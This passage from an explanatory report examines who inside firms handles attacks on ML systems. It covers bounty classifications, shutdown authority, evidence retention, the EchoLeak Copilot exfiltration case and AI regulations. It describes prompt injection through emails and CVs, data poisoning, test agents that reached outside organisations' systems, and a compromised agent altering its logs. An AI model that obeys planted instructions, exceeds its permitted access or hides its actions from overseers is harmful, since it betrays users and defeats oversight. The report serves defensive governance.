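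| Acts for another user, or changes that user's account or data | Critical if the victim doesn't have to click anything, otherwise Important | Pays up to $20,000 |
| Extracts a confidential model | Critical | Pays for the theft of model parameters |
| Only changes what the model writes | "Content-related issue", which Microsoft assesses separately | Doesn't pay; asks for a report through the product's feedback function |

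Microsoft's document ranks flaws by urgency and Google's lists what it will pay for, but both companies sort reports mainly by the harm done, so reports of the same technique can go to different teams. If a user jailbreaks a chatbot into writing something offensive, the report belongs in Google's feedback channel, but it belongs with the security staff if hidden text in an email makes the same chatbot send a colleague's files to a stranger. SecurityWeek lists prompt injection as outside the bounty, but the email attack would presumably qualify as a data leak.

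The choice of team also affects the repair. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) explains that Google's feedback function records the user's context and the model version. The company's AI safety teams use these details to diagnose the behaviour and then train the whole model to avoid it. A security team that received the same report might block only the specific wording.

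Google said it excluded jailbreaks from its first AI bounty because they usually affect only the user's own session, reviewers struggle to tell whether two are the same, and there may be infinitely many. In 2026 Anthropic, by contrast, invited researchers to report jailbreaks of its Claude Fable 5 model that unlock help with cyberattacks, and published a draft scale from 0 to 4 for rating them. Reviewers score how much an attacker gains over existing tools, how many tasks the jailbreak works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. If the attacker gains nothing, the rating is 0. Anthropic is developing a shared standard with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, partly to help developers with triage. As models become more useful to attackers, people with security training will probably handle more jailbreaks.

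Other firms shouldn't copy these rules unchanged. Under Microsoft's classification, a disguised payment that gets past a bank's fraud model would count as a content-related issue because it only changes the model's output, although that output causes the bank's loss. A hidden line that only raises a candidate's score in the employer's recruiting tool is also a content-related issue, although it could put the wrong person in the job. If the tool also emails the invitation from the recruiter's account, the same line could count as Critical, or as Important if she has to approve the email. A single product setting could therefore change which team receives the report. It is safer for one person to receive every report about the tool and track each one until another team accepts it.

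### Who may switch the model off

The security team contains an ordinary intrusion by disconnecting a machine or closing an account, often with standing permission. Containing an attack on an ML system may mean stopping the service itself. A bank that handles a million payments a month receives about 1,400 an hour. If the CISO turns off the fraud model for an hour, the bank has to let those payments through unchecked, refuse them all or check them another way.

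The head of fraud can judge which response would cost least, but may be asleep when the attack starts. The bank could let the analyst on duty switch to an earlier version of the model at any hour, but require a call to the head of fraud before anyone stops scoring. Someone on the ML team has to choose a clean version beforehand. Staff can often take smaller steps with an AI agent, such as closing its account or disabling one of its tools. The employer could stop the recruiting tool from sending invitations but still let it store CVs.

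ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, polled more than 3,400 people in auditing, governance, security, privacy and related jobs. According to its *Preview of AI Pulse Poll 2026* (2026), 56% didn't know how quickly they could halt an AI system because of a security incident, 32% thought they could do it within 60 minutes, and 7% said it would take longer. Among European respondents, ISACA found that 59% didn't know.

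In ISACA's full results, *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), 39% of respondents didn't know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding an AI system. In a commentary on the poll, ISACA reports that only 12% said their organisation had one and tested it regularly. At least 20% of respondents must therefore believe that they could halt a system within an hour without a regularly tested process.

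The 56% figure measures what respondents know, so it doesn't show that 56% of firms would be slow. A privacy officer, for example, may have no reason to know how to stop a fraud model. ISACA also sells AI courses and credentials, so it benefits if firms feel unprepared. The 12% figure is more worrying, because auditors and security staff are the most likely to have heard of a regular test.

In one survey, 28% of respondents said the board or executives would ultimately be responsible if an AI system caused harm, 18% named the chief information or technology officer, 13% named the chief information security officer, and 20% didn't know. Few of these executives will be on duty if an alarm goes off at night. ISACA recommends that firms decide who can halt an AI process, under what conditions and how quickly. A firm can test its decision by asking the chosen person to halt a process at a quiet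 time outside working hours, such as on a Sunday.

### What evidence to keep

After an ordinary break-in, investigators copy the affected disks, collect the logs and work out what happened when. After a prompt injection, the evidence is in the context, meaning everything in the model's input when it acted. Copying the model's file won't help much, because the attack doesn't alter it. The context may include a web page that the attacker has since changed, or text that disappears when the session ends. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore want firms to store the full context where nobody can tamper with it.

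Containing an attack can conflict with preserving evidence, because someone who shuts down an agent in a hurry may delete the only record of the attack. It is usually better to cut off the agent's tools and accounts first, save the session and then stop the agent.

The first column below lists some of the records that Pustozerova and colleagues recommend for agents. The last column lists who might hold them in a large firm.

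| Record | What it can help investigators find out | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|
| Messages, and documents the agent read, with their origin | Where the malicious instruction came from | Application developers |
| The agent's memory and every change to it | Whether the attacker left something behind for later | ML platform engineers |
| Each use of a tool, and the account used for it | What the agent did, and with whose permissions | Identity staff and the tools' owners |
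| How freely the agent was meant to act, and how freely it did | Whether a person could have stopped it | Product owner |
| Messages between agents | Whether the instruction spread | ML platform engineers |

Pustozerova and colleagues also ask firms to record whether an agent acted under a user's identity or its own, since investigators might otherwise blame an employee for what her agent did.

Investigators need different records for a model that classifies or scores. To find out which batch of payments poisoned its fraud model, the bank needs a copy of the training data for each version, or at least a reliable list of what went into it. Data engineers would have to start keeping these records long before anyone suspected an attack.

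The recruiting tool's logs would contain thousands of people's employment histories, so privacy staff should help decide how long the firm keeps them. But if the firm deletes them too early, it may lose the records of how a months-long attack began. A compromised agent may also alter its own logs, so the firm should store them where the agent can't change them.

The recommendations are the judgement of experts, who contributed within their own fields and didn't necessarily endorse every part of the paper. Pustozerova and colleagues call their scheme preliminary and leave open which items should be mandatory. They haven't shown that firms with these records solve more cases, but firms without them will have little to investigate. In ISACA's poll, 43% of respondents were highly confident that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leaders or regulators,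 and 27% had little or no confidence.

### Filter, permissions or retraining

Since an ML system may have no faulty code to patch, the firm first has to choose between quite different repairs.

- A filter that blocks the malicious input or removes dangerous output is usually the quickest. The application's developers or the supplier can add it, but an attacker may get past it by rephrasing.
- Taking away some of the system's permissions limits the damage even when an attack succeeds. Identity staff can do this, though the product owner has to accept the loss of a function.
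- Retraining, for example after poisoning, takes longer, and the ML team needs clean data for it. A customer who rents the model generally has to wait for the supplier.

After an attack, many firms will want to add a filter the same day and narrow permissions soon after. These repairs involve different people, so one person should keep the incident open until everyone has finished. Otherwise the developers may add the filter and close the incident before anyone has reviewed the permissions.

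Testing the repair raises the same problem as confirming the report. If 300 attempts all fail, the tester can be fairly confident that this attack now works less than 1% of the time, but a differently worded attack may succeed more often. Somebody then has to decide whether 1% is good enough. At that rate, an employer that receives 20 doctored CVs a month would wrongly approve about one candidate every five months. The product owner might accept that if approval only leads to an interview, but would be unlikely to accept the same rate for a tool that could transfer money.

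### Notifying the people affected

When a system is attacked, the firm may have to tell customers, suppliers and, where the law requires it, a regulator. It also has to tell its own staff, including the engineers who run the live service and any other departments that use the same model.

Two groups inside the firm may each think the report is the other's job. Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish safety, which protects people from an AI system, from security, which protects the system from attackers. A safety report focuses on the harm, while a security report needs more information about the attacker. If a prompt injection makes a chatbot reveal a customer's address, the case involves both safety and security, and the firm may need two reports based on the same evidence.

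Firms may also say too little about an attack because they fear exposing trade secrets. An attacker could target a system to force its owner to publish confidential details in an incident report. It makes sense to keep the full evidence inside the firm and tell each recipient only what they need to know, which requires both an investigator and a lawyer.

In 2026, agents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were testing reached the systems of outside organisations. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) compares the cases, using mostly the companies' own accounts and press reports. OpenAI was responsible for its own test infrastructure. Its staff had noticed warning signs weeks earlier, but tests resumed before anyone had connected them. Anthropic and Google used outside evaluators, so developer and evaluator could each assume that the other had checked the limits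 of the test. Google said the three organisations in its case had been told, but it did not make the matter public at first. Anthropic missed a fourth incident in its initial review and later asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate independently. Raftari proposes that developers verify the limits before and during each test, add automatic stops, and require new, evidence-based authorisation before testing resumes. A developer that adopts this would have to name one person to verify the limits and another to authorise the restart.

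### EchoLeak, from report to fix

A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office programs, shows how long these steps can take at a company with plenty of specialists. An outsider could obtain a firm's internal data by emailing an employee, who didn't have to click anything. Researchers at Aim Security, a start-up that sells protection for AI systems, found the flaw in January 2025 after about three months of work on the product. They named it EchoLeak, and it is listed in the public register of vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711.

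Aim reported the flaw to the Microsoft Security Response Center, which investigates reports about all of the company's products. Microsoft tried a first fix in April and found further problems in May, according to *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025). *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates the final fix to May, about four months after the report. Goldman says the whole process took five months, which is roughly the time from the report to 11 June, when Microsoft and Aim made the flaw public.

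Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman that this was very long for such a flaw. He said one reason was the time it took to involve the right Microsoft teams and explain the problem to them. This is one party's account, and Aim gains customers if AI assistants seem dangerous. It is plausible, though, because the triage should have been easy. Microsoft's classification already rated prompt injection that steals data without a click as Critical, and EchoLeak received that rating, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. Staff would still have had to find the people who could repair the flaw.

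According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft's repair was to add filters and narrow Copilot's access. Copilot now removes certain links and embedded images from outside content, and Microsoft reportedly added options that keep external messages out of some of Copilot's work. The second measure makes Copilot less useful, since a customer's email may contain what an employee is looking for. Neither measure involves retraining the model, and Gruss argued that a lasting repair would require a fundamental redesign of agents.

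Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers and required no action from them. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, an entry in a vulnerability database, has a tag for services that only the supplier hosts, so security teams had no update to install. For the first few months, they also couldn't have known there was anything to look for. Microsoft had good reason to keep quiet, because an early warning would also have helped attackers.

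After 11 June, a customer could still ask whether anyone had used the flaw against it that spring. Its employees would be little help, because the malicious email could include an instruction for Copilot not to mention the email. The customer would need records of what Copilot had read and written, or have to rely on Microsoft's statement that it had no evidence of real attacks. A security team that closes the case when it reads "no customer action required" may never check whether it has those records.

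## What laws and standards require firms to assign

A new European security standard defines three roles, but it assigns them to organisations rather than to staff within them. The trade publication AI News describes ownership of AI risk as a persistent difficulty for businesses and claims that the standard "resolves this" by defining the roles. However, a bank that builds and runs its own model holds at least two of them and still has to decide what its data scientists and its security analysts should each do.

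Most other laws and standards leave the same decision to the firm. The EU AI Act sets its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems, such as tools for screening job applicants, and separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models. The UK has a code of practice on AI security, which the European standards body ETSI turned into the standard AI News praised. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI. NIST's profile applies the agency's general cybersecurity framework to AI. California has a law on the largest AI developers.

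| Instrument | Status and dates | Security against attacks on models? | Written responsibilities? | Names the function? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Law; high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Yes, including poisoning and evasion | No | No |
| AI Act, Article 17 | Same dates | Indirectly | Yes, for management and staff | No |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Same dates | No, but requires monitoring and logs | Only for human oversight | No |
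| AI Act, Article 55 | Law; applies since 2 August 2025 | Yes | Not in the article; yes in the code of practice | Partly, in the code of practice |
| UK code | Voluntary; January 2025 | Yes | For organisations | No |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary standard; adopted December 2025 | Yes | For organisations | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, with certification; December 2023 | Through the firm's own risk assessment | Yes | Top management assigns the roles |
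| NIST profile | Voluntary; preliminary draft of December 2025 | Yes | Yes | Leadership is accountable |
| California's SB 53 | Law; in force since January 2026 | Theft of and tampering with unreleased models | Internal governance practices | No |

### A duty on a company and a duty on a team

The AI Act gives most duties to a provider or a deployer. Roughly, a provider develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name, and a deployer uses the system in its work. Both are usually companies. If someone poisons a provider's training data, a regulator can act against the company without first finding out whether the data engineers or the data scientists should have noticed. The advantage is that the company can't excuse itself by pointing to a gap between two departments. But the company still has to decide who within it accepts the risk, pays for the defences and does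 the work.

The AI Act Service Desk, which the European Commission runs to answer firms' questions, confirms that the Act requires no particular internal governance and no "AI officer". EU data protection law, by contrast, requires some organisations to appoint a data protection officer, who reports to top management and takes no instructions on how to do the job. Legislators had a fair reason not to require a specific function for AI, since no single one would suit both a large bank and a start-up.

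If the employer with the recruiting tool hires in the EU, its role under the EU AI Act depends on where the tool came from. An employer that bought a finished screening product is a deployer. One whose developers built the tool on a hosted model is probably both provider and deployer, and one that turns a general-purpose assistant into a CV-ranking tool may also become a provider. Article 17 requires only providers to have a written accountability framework, so the employer that bought its tool could comply with the Act without naming anyone responsible for dealing with attacks on it.

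### The EU AI Act

*Article 15* of the AI Act (AI Act Service Desk) requires high-risk systems to withstand outsiders' attempts to exploit their weaknesses and alter their use, output or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must have technical measures to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve poisoning of training data or pre-trained components, evasion, and attacks on confidentiality. The list doesn't mention prompt injection, but the general duty seems wide enough to cover instructions in a CV that change a screening tool's verdict.

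Different teams often handle preventing, detecting and resolving an attack, but Article 15 of the EU AI Act doesn't divide these jobs among them. It calls for "technical and organisational measures" against errors and faults, but only for technical solutions against attacks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al.) also identifies shortcomings in Articles 15 and 55, and aims to bring the legal terms closer to those of ML research.

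AI Act Service Desk's *Article 17* comes closest to addressing who is responsible inside firms. It requires a provider to have a written quality management system, including "an accountability framework setting out the responsibilities of the management and other staff". The framework must cover the twelve other items on the article's list, such as data management, testing, risk management and incident reporting. Security against attacks has no separate item, but falls under risk management and the technical specifications a provider uses to meet Article 15. A firm could therefore name someone for each of the twelve items and still have nobody who considers evasion attacks their responsibility.

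Smaller providers may do all this on a smaller scale. Financial institutions can meet most of Article 17, including the accountability framework, by following the governance rules they already have under financial services law. The bank's fraud model probably falls outside Articles 15 and 17, because the Act counts credit scoring as high-risk but makes an exception for detecting financial fraud. When the Commission proposed the Act, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

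A new European standard, EN 18286, turns Article 17 into requirements that an auditor can check. According to VDE, a German technical association, the draft called for a provider's strategy to give responsibility to top management and define roles throughout the organisation. The law firm CMS explains that once the EU cites the standard in its Official Journal, providers that follow it will be presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. BSI, which sells standards, reasonably describes it as a practical basis for defining responsibilities, though the provider still has to decide which team holds each one.

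AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign human oversight to individuals who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Oversight isn't the same as security, though. For example, a recruiter overseeing a hiring system could still miss a doctored CV. Deployers remain free to organise their own staff.

They must also suspend a system if they have reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, so somebody must have the power to suspend it. They must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Microsoft's Copilot assistant isn't in itself a high-risk system, but six months of logs would have just covered the five months between the EchoLeak report and its publication.

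None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July postponed them, the National Law Review reports. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems with listed uses, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

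Since 2 August 2025, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, have had to report serious incidents, protect their models and the physical infrastructure they run on, and attack their own models to find weaknesses. These duties are set out in *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), which doesn't mention staff but lets providers rely on a code of practice to show that they comply.

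That code, which the Commission published in July 2025, goes further than any of the articles. Companies that sign its chapter on safety and security agree to define responsibilities at every level, from the board to the operational teams. An executive who monitors the risks must not also run research or product development. Banks give their model validators similar independence. However, signing is voluntary, only a handful of companies make such models, and the chapter covers large-scale harm rather than smaller problems such as a doctored CV.

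### The UK code and the ETSI standard

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) has 13 principles and is explicitly about attacks on models. It defines five groups, three of which have most of the work:

- Developers create or adapt a model or system.
- System operators put it into service in their own infrastructure.
- Data custodians control who may use the data and look after its integrity.

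The other two groups are "affected entities" and end-users, who include a firm's own employees. Twelve of the principles state which groups they mainly apply to, and eleven of those name at least two. The detailed provisions are more precise: for example, developers must record where they obtained public training data, and system operators must log what the system and its users do.

One company can belong to several groups, and the code is inconsistent about which ones. Its definition makes a firm that creates a model and deploys it internally both a developer and a system operator, but its table of examples lists an "organisation that creates an AI system for in-house use" only as a developer. A firm that relied on the table could conclude that another organisation was responsible for logging, even though no other organisation is involved.

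The provisions under Principle 4, "Enable human responsibility for AI systems", are about letting people oversee the system and understand its output, not about naming owners. A few other provisions concern roles within the firm. Security training must fit each person's role, and if a developer's data custodian works in the same organisation, the developer must include them in discussions about what data the system needs.

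The code also separates requirements ("shall") from recommendations ("should"). System operators must keep logs, but analysing them for signs of an attack is only recommended, so a firm could meet every requirement without anyone reading its logs. Operators must also test a system before deploying it, but using independent testers is only recommended.

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) keeps the code's principles and groups. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw any conflicting standard of their own. It therefore becomes a national standard in the countries concerned, but firms don't have to follow it unless a law or contract requires them to. ETSI also linked the groups to roles in the AI Act. Developers can be providers, and system operators can be deployers, or providers if they change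 the system. This is useful to lawyers, but it only matches one set of organisations to another, so it still doesn't establish how ML platform engineers and the security team should divide the work within a firm.

### ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's profile and California's law

ISO/IEC 42001 focuses more on a firm's internal organisation. Top management must assign responsibilities and authority for the relevant roles and communicate them within the firm. One control covers defining roles for AI work according to the organisation's needs, and the accompanying guidance suggests security as one area that may need them. The standard has no separate control for poisoning or evasion, so a firm will consider these attacks only if someone includes them in its risk assessment.

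NIST published a preliminary draft of its Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence in December 2025. It covers the security of AI systems and the use of AI by defenders and attackers. Under the underlying framework, an organisation's leaders are accountable for cybersecurity risk, and should establish and enforce roles and provide matching resources. The framework describes the results a firm should aim for, but the firm chooses who should achieve them.

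California's SB 53 applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, not to firms that only rent models. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they protect the parameters of unreleased models from unauthorised copying or changes by insiders and outsiders. They must also describe the internal governance that ensures they follow the framework. A company could meet this requirement by describing a committee, a chief security officer or a network of champions. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

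### Whether a required owner would close the gap

Interviews by Mink and colleagues suggested that requirements change what people work on. A rule that covers attacks on models and requires firms to say who deals with them would reach people whom research papers haven't reached. It would also show where nobody is responsible, because whoever fills in the framework would have to write a name or leave a blank. The named person could then cite the rule when asking for time and money, which a volunteer can't do.

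Regulators may also expect more than a list of job titles. The Article 17 guide from AESIA, the Spanish agency that supervises AI, has about seven pages on the accountability framework, more than on communication, documentation and resource management combined.

Many firms, however, may well produce only the document. The IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, describes teams that point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough to meet the human oversight requirement in Article 26. This is an observation rather than a measurement, but it is plausible. An organisational chart shows who reports to whom, but not who may switch off a fraud model outside working hours or whether that person knows they have the authority.

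At the employer, a compliance officer could record the CISO as responsible for the recruiting tool's security. The entry would look complete to an auditor who only reads documents, even if the CISO still had no say over when the tool goes live. Naming the CISO might even weaken security if the engineers concluded that it was no longer their concern.

It is too early to tell from enforcement which outcome is more common. Articles 15, 17 and 26 don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models only since August 2026, and no regulator enforces the UK code. Auditors have certified firms against ISO/IEC 42001 for longer, but they usually share their reports only with the client. We found no public case in which a regulator or auditor tested whether naming an owner had reduced attacks.

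The rules will probably help most in firms where nobody has ever asked who owns security, and least in firms where everyone knows who the owner is but ignores them. An auditor can tell the two apart by asking what the owner has done. A rejected batch of training data, a delayed launch or a feature removed after a test is hard to fake, and each shows that the owner could overrule colleagues. The UK code adds a similar check: developers and system operators must test their incident plans as well as write them, and a test requires the person named in the plan to respond.
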